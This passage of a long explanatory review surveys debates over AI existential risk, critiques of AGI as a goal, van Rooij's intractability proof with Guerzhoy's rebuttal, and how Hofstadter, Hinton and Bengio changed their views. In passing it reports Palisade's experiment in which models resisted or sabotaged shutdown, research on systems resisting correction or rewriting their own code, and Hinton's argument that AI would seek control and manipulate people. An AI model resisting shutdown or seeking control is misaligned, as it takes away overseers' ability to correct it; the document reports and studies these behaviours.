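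Swoboda and colleagues examined the political form of the argument, which they set out as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who want to regulate themselves, corporate messages about the future instead of the present, and laws aimed at future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the critics feared.

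Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudiced material from training data helps with bias, but someone worried about extinction might think it a waste of effort. They also accept that the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety concentrated on existential risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but they base this on a handful of mostly American examples, and one of the researchers works for the institute that published the pause letter. Nobody can say what legislators would have done without the warnings, and critics have not shown that the warnings drew attention away from present harms.

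Another way to examine the charge is to look at what safety researchers work on. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, selected from nearly 2,800 found by searching two large academic databases and following references from 11 influential papers. It sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, as when a program misreads a blurred image. Other groups dealt with poor monitoring, badly specified goals, deliberate attacks, and machines that do damage while learning by trial and error. The smallest of the eight groups covered undesirable behaviour by the system itself, such as resisting correction or rewriting its own code, and included the few papers directly about extinction.

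Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, such as that done for aircraft, and that presenting it as the study of extinction drives away people who could contribute. But their figures describe only part of the field. They stopped searching in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, which is where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. Their search terms included "robust", which favours papers on reliability.

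The review also does not answer Gebru and colleagues. A paper on blurred images concerns present systems, but it does nothing for an artist whose pictures a company has taken, and none of the eight groups is about exploited workers or concentrated power. Part of the disagreement is over the word "safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition, under which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI systems counts as AI safety. Work on bias would then be safety work, and the two could hardly compete. But they argue that this definition fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations describe their own field, and much of the critics' complaint was about those descriptions.

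### A small movement with rich donors

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the fullest case against the ideas behind the field in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, seven movements that share many members. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements to early twentieth-century eugenics, by way of transhumanism, and see the influence of eugenics in the movements' preoccupation with IQ. They regard the hope that AGI will bring paradise and the fear that it will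 kill everyone as two forms of the same belief.

Torres, who spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains at most half of why the leading AI companies exist. According to Torres, DeepMind's founders already thought superintelligence would be the turning point of history before Google became interested in making money from it.

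Much of this is historically accurate, at least for Legg and DeepMind. It fits others less well, such as Russell, who reached his worry through the ordinary mathematics of his field. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that people who work on alignment also complain that the acronym lumps distinct ideas together.

An idea's origins are poor evidence of whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also did much to found modern statistics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list from Gebru's own institute, DAIR, includes an article on that connection, but the connection doesn't show that statistical methods give wrong answers. A field's origins can still affect which questions its researchers ask and whom they listen to.

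Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied that influence more directly in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe a community sustained by web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company because people in the group recommended it, and then read safety research on the same forums. Each activity attracts people already convinced by the others. Ahmed began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding much of the community's work. Some computer science professors used his grants to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and, she told Hendrix, thought of the money as just another grant. His fund collapsed with his company that year, but the community kept growing. The Future of Life Institute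 received $665 million from a single donor whose money also came from cryptocurrency.

This is a more serious criticism than the one about eugenics. If a few donors share a view, researchers who hold it will find work more easily than those who don't, and the number of people who agree is then weaker evidence that they are right. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building an intellectual world of their own, safety researchers escaped some of academia's faults and perhaps lost some of its strengths. But Open Philanthropy's $336 million is about a seventy-fifth of what investors put into generative AI in one year. If money is being diverted from the study of present harms, far more of it is going into building AI than into safety research.

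### Whether anyone can test the claims

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test an AGI for safety, because nobody has defined what it is for. Engineers test a product against its intended use. If a program is meant to detect a disease in scans, they can count how many cases it misses and how many healthy patients it wrongly flags. A program meant to do everything has no defined set of cases to test. Gebru and Torres make this argument in an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, and conclude that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

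Almost all safety researchers would agree that nobody can check a general system thoroughly, and this is a large part of why they fear one. They disagree with Gebru and Torres about what to do, because most of them expect companies to build general systems anyway and would rather have incomplete tests than none. The tests for existing models are certainly incomplete. OpenAI's hacking exercises, for instance, cannot show what a model will do in a hospital.

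Another version of the complaint is about predictions of disaster. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, quotes a *Washington Post* article that called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and cited critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Researchers can't test human extinction by experiment, because nobody would survive to report the result, and the papers on extinction that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found were theoretical.

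But the prediction depends on intermediate claims, some of which researchers can test. One, drawn from instrumental convergence, is that a machine will resist being switched off. Palisade's shutdown experiment could have found no sign of such resistance, but it found a good deal. If more capable models had proved steadily more willing to accept correction, that would also have counted against the theory. Engineers similarly estimate the risk of a rare reactor accident by testing the reactor's parts, although they understand how those parts fit together much better than anyone understands how a language model works. Researchers still have only arguments for or against the last step, from a model that sabotages a shutdown program to one that overpowers humanity.

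### Whose interests the warnings serve

A writer for The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning why the people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to worry about it. One answer was that warning of a hypothetical danger costs a company much less than repairing the harm it is doing now. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, which otherwise tries to reconcile the two sides, lists further advantages. Talk of extinction makes jobs at AI companies sound important, makes the product sound immensely powerful to investors, and helps companies shape the rules. If governments decide that only a few trusted firms can handle something so dangerous, the largest firms will be rid of smaller competitors.

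In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Alexander called all these stories "clearly false". He pointed out that many people who give the same warnings have nothing to sell. They include academics with no company ties, two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, and employees who gave up valuable shares when they resigned. The third winner, LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

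Alexander's other main argument is that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger of superintelligence before he had a product to promote. He discussed it with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

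Alexander has shown that company leaders did not invent the danger to sell software. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco have normally played down the risks of their products, and that a company that frightened the public would be inviting stricter rules. But companies can still profit from sincere warnings. Amodei may have been afraid of superintelligence since 2013, and Anthropic may still gain if customers conclude that its models are extraordinarily powerful or if new rules suit large firms. Gebru and colleagues' demand that companies answer for present harms doesn't depend on whether the warnings are sincere.

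His evidence about Amodei also supports Torres's claim that the founders of these companies believed in superintelligence before there was money in it. Critics who complain of both ideology and marketing have to decide how much weight to give each, because the more they attribute to ideology, the less reason they have to suspect a marketing plan.

### Warnings from staff and the backlash of 2026

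In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow that progress. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to ask for ways to slow its own work. But the signatories did not commit their employers to slowing down, and limits on every company would keep the leading ones ahead.

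On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic over the danger of AI, in posts that drew 173 million views. Weeks of news coverage followed, and Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed developing ways to control the pace of AI development. A campaign against the people giving the warnings also followed. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posters called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked the evaluators at METR or said that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were a "HOAX".

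Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that the AI industry supports. Others had no known link to the industry, and a few were on the left and dismissed the fears as corporate hype. He looked for accounts that were pushing this message, so his results cannot show what sceptics in general think, and many people can post the same thing at once without coordinating. He also grants that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny themselves. Still, his findings make it hard to treat "the industry" as having a single interest, since some of its leaders were asking for a slowdown while some of its investors paid for campaigns against one.

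The accusations of 2026 resembled those of 2023, that AI safety was a strange ideology funded by a few rich donors and a plot to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, but many of the people making them now wanted the opposite result. Gebru and colleagues had attacked the pause letter because they wanted companies to face more regulation, and sooner. The accounts Johnston studied mostly wanted AI left unregulated, which would do nothing for the artists or the data workers. On regulation, the critics of 2023 are closer to the safety advocates than to these new opponents.

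Some people sympathetic to AI safety had already urged the movement to take up nearer concerns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued in 2026 that a technical community had warned of extinction before building a broad coalition. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning organisations, tested messages on the public and reported that warnings of extinction moved people less than warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health. The response to Coxon complicates that finding. According to polling Johnston cites, the importance people attached to AI rose more in one week of September than in the whole year before. However, Trippenbach and colleagues were writing about sustained support, which a week of alarm does not yet establish.

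## The rejection of AGI as a scientific goal, and a proof that it cannot be learned

Some critics want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped write the reply to the pause letter, argued for this in 2025 with 15 colleagues because they thought the goal encourages bad science. The year before, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, had gone further with Guest and other colleagues. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they announced a mathematical proof that nobody can create a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time by training a program on data.

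Neural networks had often gone on to do things that psychologists said they could not do, but no later network could overturn a sound proof. Van Rooij and colleagues also concede more than some sceptics do. They assume that thinking is a form of computation, so they accept that AGI is possible in principle, and deny only that anyone can find the right program by learning it from examples of human behaviour. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, by contrast, has used Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that human thought goes beyond anything an ordinary computer can compute.

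### Problems that take too long

A problem is intractable if the work of solving it grows so quickly with its size that no computer could solve large cases. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³, so a method that needs 2ⁿ steps is not fast. When n is 10, n² is 100 and 2ⁿ is 1,024, but when n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, a computer would take a hundred-thousandth of a second to perform 100² steps and about 40 trillion years to perform 2¹⁰⁰. A computer twice as fast, using the 2ⁿ method for the same length of time, could only increase n from 100 to 101.

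Many important problems belong to a class called NP, in which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one is hard. An example is drawing up an exam timetable in which no student has two exams at once. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

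### Dr Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample error-free examples of what people do in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Each situation s is a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour is a shorter or longer string of the same kind. Out of all the possible behaviours B, only some, written B_s, are ones that a person might display in situation s. The examples come from a distribution D, which represents human behaviour. Ingenia has to find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, that satisfies this condition:

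Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a new situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is the probability that it would do so by choosing at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above that. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, so random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If n is 10 and the margin is 1/n², the program passes with 26 per cent. Ingenia's method need only have a non-negligible chance of producing such a program.

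Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low on purpose. They reason that if even Ingenia's task is intractable, then real engineers, who have messy data and higher ambitions, must face an even harder one.

### How the proof works

The proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that is NP-hard by a theorem in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives examples that each consist of a string of digits and an answer, 0 or 1. The solver is promised that either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to say which is true. A solver who has failed to find a good program cannot tell whether none exists or the search has missed it.

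Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. The solver can give it the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, treating each string as a situation and each answer as a behaviour, and then test the resulting program on fresh examples. The solver repeats this enough times and keeps the program with the best score. If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find at least one program that beats chance. If no good program exists, even the best score will be close to half. Every step is fast, so the whole procedure would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia cannot have such a method.

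They conclude from this that present AI systems are "decoys" that resemble minds only in undemanding tests, and that however much they improve, they will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations". They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind one ability at a time, because a quick way to make and combine the parts would be a quick way to make the whole.

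### The assumption and the events of October 2026

The theorem rules out a fast method for Ingenia's task only if some problems in NP are outside BPP, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly if it may make random choices and occasionally be wrong. This is because such a method would imply that NP lies inside BPP. A reader in *Research paper*, a discussion thread on a Buddhist forum, pointed out that this condition appears only in a footnote and an appendix. Most specialists believe the condition holds, and relying on it is normal in the field, so it is not a special weakness of this proof.

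In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof that a computer checked. The hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP about satisfying a list of logical conditions at once, needs exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The result does not refute the assumption behind van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, because a method can be quicker than exponential and still not count as fast. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but when n is 10,000 it would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, as many as in the 40-trillion-year calculation. Whether every problem in NP has a fast solution remains an open question.

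The refutation weakens van Rooij and colleagues' claim about the size of the obstacle. Their stated assumption implies only that the work grows faster than any fixed power of n, which can still be much slower than exponential growth. Their conclusion that engineers would need "astronomical" resources requires a stronger assumption, and the best-known assumption of that kind has turned out to be false.

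### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) raises a more damaging objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointing out that the symbol D changes meaning. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, Ingenia's method has to work on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, which may have nothing to do with people, so the proof does not apply to a method that learned human behaviour well but failed on those examples.

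According to Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, the proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern a computer could quickly generate. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Cryptographers, for instance, design functions that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. A program that cannot learn such a function might still learn to hold a conversation.

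Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and people writing English mostly produce grammatical sentences. To show that the proof ignores such structure, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" with the task of recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to recognise those photographs, even though a neural network did so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness.

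This also undermines the argument from Ingenia's ideal conditions. Perfect data make the imaginary task easier than the real one, but having to handle any possible pattern makes it harder. Nobody can say which effect is larger, so the theorem does not set a minimum difficulty for building AGI.

Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would need to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for a method well suited to it. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their design already assumes a good deal about how images are organised. A defender of the proof might answer that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including encryption, so human behaviour does contain patterns that no method can learn. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become much easier if the data include the person's written working. If the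 data leave out a secret key, the task is impossible but uninteresting, because another person without the key could not predict the result either, and a machine's failure would therefore reveal nothing about its intelligence.

His objection defeats the proof as a claim about human minds. He does not claim that AGI is learnable, and says that nobody has proved that either. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the proof, published his reply in 2026.

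The performance of existing systems also counts against how van Rooij and colleagues apply their theorem. They wrote that these systems fail even Ingenia's low standard. But a chatbot's reply to a question is usually sensible, while a random string of letters almost never is, so chatbots do far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which careful testing exposed real differences between models and people, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do far better than chance.

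Van Rooij and colleagues have a better case against one of their main targets, the claim that AGI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces that claim to writers such as Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge was more certain that machines would transform humanity than of how they would do it. Nick Bostrom treats such a transformation as likely but not guaranteed. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has a method certain to produce AGI. This counts against Vinge's view but hardly affects Bostrom's, since engineers often succeed without any guarantee that they will.

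### Children and evolution

Children learn a great deal of human behaviour from examples, which seems to conflict with a proof that nobody can learn it that way. Van Rooij and colleagues answer this objection only indirectly, by distinguishing between having a mind and finding one. They allow that every computation in human thinking may be tractable, so that people can think as quickly as they do. But they consider it intractable to use a record of what people do to find a program that behaves like a person.

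This explains how an adult can think, but not how a child comes to speak like the people around her. She has to match existing behaviour from limited examples, and she ends up doing it far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that she is born with a brain suited to the task, much as Chomsky holds, but that would concede Guerzhoy's point that a learner with the right starting assumptions can master structured data quickly. The proof gives no reason to think that engineers can't find suitable starting assumptions too.

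Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, makes a similar argument about evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is an intractable problem, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions or an exponentially unlikely event happened. He would sooner doubt the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions than believe in such luck. The child is the better example, because Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns copying a given pattern of behaviour, and evolution had no pattern to copy.

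The theorem also raises an awkward question about cognitive science, because van Rooij had argued in 2021, with Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan and Todd Wareham, that working out which mental processes produce people's behaviour is itself intractable. According to *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025), a post on a philosophy blog, they found that this holds even for scientists with complete and error-free data. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that, as a consequence, explaining minds can no more be automated than creating them. They conclude that cognitive science can still make progress, but only slowly, by careful thought about theories. But if scientists can make progress on an intractable problem by choosing sensibly which theories to try, engineers can presumably do the same with designs.

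### Theories of the mind without replicas

Van Rooij and colleagues want cognitive scientists to keep using ideas from computing but give up what they call makeism. Makeists believe that building a mind is possible and would be enough to explain it. Some also believe that nobody can explain a mind without building one. Van Rooij and colleagues find the first belief in Herbert Simon's early announcements and blame makeism for the later separation of AI and psychology. When nobody could build a mind, many who had hoped to learn about people that way lost interest.

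They also argue against makeism without relying on the proof. Different programs can produce the same behaviour. A computer can sort a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbours, or by inserting each name in turn where it belongs. Either procedure could run on silicon chips, water pipes or a group of people passing cards. An observer who sees only the sorted list cannot tell which procedure produced it. Similarly, a network that answers questions as people do might work quite differently from a person. Van Rooij and Guest have since compared such models to tide tables, which predict high water accurately without explaining why the sea rises.

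Computing can still help psychologists by ruling theories out. Suppose a theory holds that someone choosing guests from among 40 acquaintances compares every guest list and picks the best. There are 2⁴⁰ lists, more than a trillion, so nobody can compare them all. The theorist has to find a version a person could carry out, such as judging each acquaintance separately, which takes only 40 judgements. The revised theory also makes a new prediction, that hosts will sometimes invite two people who can't stand each other. Van Rooij and colleagues think this kind of revision teaches psychologists more than another program that imitates people. They also approve of simulations that test whether a proposed mechanism could produce an effect, provided nobody mistakes the simulation for the mind.

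This advice is sound even though the proof fails, because a perfect imitation of a person would still leave open how people think. But van Rooij and colleagues are too dismissive of what trained networks can contribute. They recommend using simulations to find out how something could possibly happen, and language models have shown how grammar could possibly be learned.

### The campaign against AI in universities

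Olivia Guest, van Rooij's colleague at Radboud, extended the criticism from theories of mind to the everyday use of AI products. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), Guest and colleagues complained that companies were adding chatbots to software that universities already used, without giving staff or students a say. They wanted universities to resist the industry's marketing, protect critical thinking and academic freedom, and respect the choice to refuse AI in teaching and research. In a separate preprint, Guest and van Rooij concluded that "contemporary AI is research misconduct". In a 2026 Radboud University news release, van Rooij put part of the blame on academic life. She said that universities ask researchers for as many papers as possible, although good science is slow, and that this tempts researchers to use AI as a "cheat code".

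Their warning is strongest for psychology experiments in which researchers replace human participants with a language model. The model's answers are evidence about the model, and researchers would still have to study people to find out whether they answer the same way. A mathematician who uses AI to write a proof that a computer then checks line by line is much harder to accuse of misconduct. Teachers also have options besides refusing AI or using it uncritically. One contributor to *Research paper* described an assignment in which students must have an AI system answer the question and then criticise its answer using their own reading.

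### Whether AGI should guide the field

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, object to guiding a whole field by one vague target. Their objection does not depend on any claim about what machines can learn. They think the shared term hides disagreement about what researchers are trying to build. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Both standards involve a judgement about what is worth having, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to make such judgements openly instead of presenting them as technical matters.

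They also argue that vague goals lead to weak experiments. A researcher looking for signs of general intelligence can treat almost any improved score as a success if nobody has said beforehand what would count as failure. They mention one group that found "imagination" in a model that could link objects to a wider visual context. "Generality" is also vague, and they list eight meanings of it, including the ability to handle many tasks, many kinds of data or data unlike anything in training. Developers who promise a general system can put off deciding who will use it and for what. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", after the "technical debt" programmers build up by taking shortcuts they will have to fix later.

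Another complaint is that money and luck often decide which goals researchers pursue. High scores on popular tests bring prestige even when the tests poorly predict how a system will work in practice, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that ARC has become another such contest. They recall that the AI industry once invested in expert systems while most researchers neglected neural networks, and they fear that concentrating on AGI could repeat the mistake. The cost of training large models also leaves the choice of goals to a few companies. Users and data labellers have little influence on that choice, and so do psychologists, whose field has studied intelligence for generations.

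Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals instead of one, spread computing power more evenly among them, and involve more people in choosing them. If the field must have a single aim, they suggest that it be to support and benefit human beings. Unlike Weizenbaum, they do not argue that computers should never do certain tasks.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed levels of AGI, similar to those used for self-driving cars, that separated questions about ability from predictions and risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such efforts might remove some of the faults they describe. They still reject the goal, partly because its supporters usually want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think people attach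 so many hopes and fears to the term that no careful definition could control how it is used.

The best argument for keeping AGI as a goal is what pursuing it has produced. AI researchers spent decades on specific goals, and by Brooks's account their results were often narrow. Language models then became good at translation, programming and answering questions through broad training that was not designed for any one of those tasks. Aiming for generality was productive even though nobody could define it well. The neglect of neural networks can support either side, since it shows both the danger of following a fashion and the value of persisting with an ambitious idea that most colleagues have dismissed.

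The proposed replacement has the same fault as AGI, because people disagree at least as much about what benefits humans as about what intelligence is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a stronger case when they ask researchers to say in advance what would count as failure. Researchers who keep AGI as a goal can do this too. Chollet's definition, for example, was specific enough that he changed his forecasts when systems did better on his puzzles than he had expected.

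## Researchers who changed their minds, and those who did not

Few critics of AGI have dropped their objections altogether. Chollet brought his forecast forward when AI systems did well on his puzzles, and Pinker now favours regulating AI but still finds extinction far-fetched. Douglas Hofstadter, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their views more in 2023 and explained why. Their accounts are good evidence of what can change an expert's mind but poor evidence of how many experts have changed theirs, because journalists report the reversals of famous people and seldom interview people whose views have stayed the same.

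### Hofstadter's collapsing beliefs

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self could arise from a physical brain. He learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program, and he came to see AI as the attempt to make rigid machines behave fluidly. In 2008 he doubted that AGI would arrive within a couple of centuries because, as LessWrong quotes him, life and intelligence are "far more complex" than enthusiasts believed. He also said he preferred computers to stay "very very stupid", in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008). He thought that the future predicted by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which machines overtake people, would "spell the end of human life".

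In June 2023, Kim asked Hofstadter about recent progress in AI on her podcast (episode *Doug Hofstadter*). He said he had expected to wait hundreds of years for anything like a human mind, and had never imagined that computers would surpass one. Now part of him guessed five years, part guessed twenty, and part had no idea. He said some of his core beliefs were "collapsing". He feared that AI would become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches, and he thought about this every day.

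Hofstadter's alarm had been growing for years. He told Kim that some systems had given him pause about twenty years earlier, and he listed Deep Blue, the Go programs, machine translation and finally chatbots that wrote poetry. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opened her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* with a May 2014 meeting at Google where he told the engineers he was terrified. Yet he kept criticising the systems themselves. The forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* presents the 2023 interview alongside his earlier criticism of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

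Hofstadter also told Kim that critics are wrong to call everything a chatbot produces meaningless. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that built grammatical sentences from random words, and he had wondered why his own sentences meant something when the program's did not. He decided that symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world. His program's words did not do this, but ChatGPT's mostly do, although it had also produced a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (when n is 1, the number is 4). He reasoned that if the words have meaning, there are ideas behind them, and therefore some thinking and some degree of consciousness. Each step is open to challenge. For example, a thermometer's reading reliably tracks the temperature, but people don't think the thermometer has ideas.

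Hofstadter was also surprised by how the models work. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had explained the self as a "strange loop", in which a system comes to represent itself. Signals pass through a language model's network in only one direction, and Hofstadter had not thought that anything deep could come out of such a network. He concluded that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had believed. His description leaves out one loop, in which a model adds each word it produces to the text it reads before choosing the next. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, regards this as mere feedback. He points out that nobody had to build self-reference into the models, yet they can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can. Penrose, like Hofstadter, had thought self-reference essential to the success or failure of AI, but he believed no computer could capture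 it.

Hofstadter's change of mind was partial. In July 2023, a few weeks after the interview appeared, he examined an answer GPT-4 had written in his voice about why he wrote his book, and he called the answer a travesty. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), he thought it an illusion that machines could validly replace human authors. This was consistent with his fear, which was about where the technology was going.

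He was still frightened two years later. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that in about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether humanity's artificial successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the title's date to 2093, and in 2025 he was wondering about 2033, only eight years away rather than the original 500. His dates were never very consistent, since 2093 fits badly with the doubts he expressed in 2008.

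### Hinton and the advantage of identical copies

Hinton studied psychology before he turned to AI. In 1986 he, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised back-propagation, a method of training a network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. For most of his career he believed that such methods could not produce anything better than the brain, which had the benefit of millions of years of evolution. He left Google in May 2023, aged 75. The New Statesman reported that he told an audience in Cambridge that month that he had "suddenly changed" his mind a few months before.

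Hinton argued that digital neural networks can share what they learn more easily than people can. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a network and give each copy different text. Each copy calculates how its connection strengths should change, the software averages the results, and every copy applies the average, so all of them learn from everything that any of them read. Fortune (2023) quotes Hinton comparing this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Humans can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. Someone who understands quantum mechanics has to put it into words, and the listener has to work hard to reconstruct it.

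Bengio, who found the argument persuasive, added that speech carries only about 39 bits of information a second. At that rate, it would take about 13,000 years to read aloud a network's trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, whereas a connection that carries 100 billion bits a second would copy them in under three minutes. The comparison is crude, because most of those bits are not separate facts that anyone would need to be told, but the difference is still enormous.

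Hinton's argument explains how a model can know more than any individual. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports his remark that models such as GPT-4 know a thousand times as much as a person but have far fewer connections than a brain. The argument does not show that models learn more from each example than a person does, and Lake and other psychologists have good evidence that they learn less. The sharing also happens mainly during training. A copy answering questions from the public does not usually change its connection strengths, so the other copies learn nothing from the conversation.

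The argument also does not show that a machine with so much knowledge would be dangerous. To argue that it would be, Hinton relied on a form of instrumental convergence. He expected people to let AI systems set their own subgoals, and thought the systems would soon find that having more control helps with almost any goal. He also thought they would have learned how to manipulate people from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. This part of his case was old. His change of mind was about whether machines would be clever enough for it to matter.

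Hinton has since become more worried. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton said in November 2026, at the annual Toronto lectures named after him, that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

### Bengio's account of looking away

Bengio published his own explanation, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, in August 2023. He wrote it partly to correct a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said. In it, he recalls reading Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument that a machine's goals might diverge from people's, but he did not change the direction of his research.

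He says he thought at the time that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he could hardly feel threatened by them. He expected society to enjoy many benefits long before the danger arrived. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from existing systems, which would make it hard to design safeguards in advance. Littman made a similar point in his joke about airbags.

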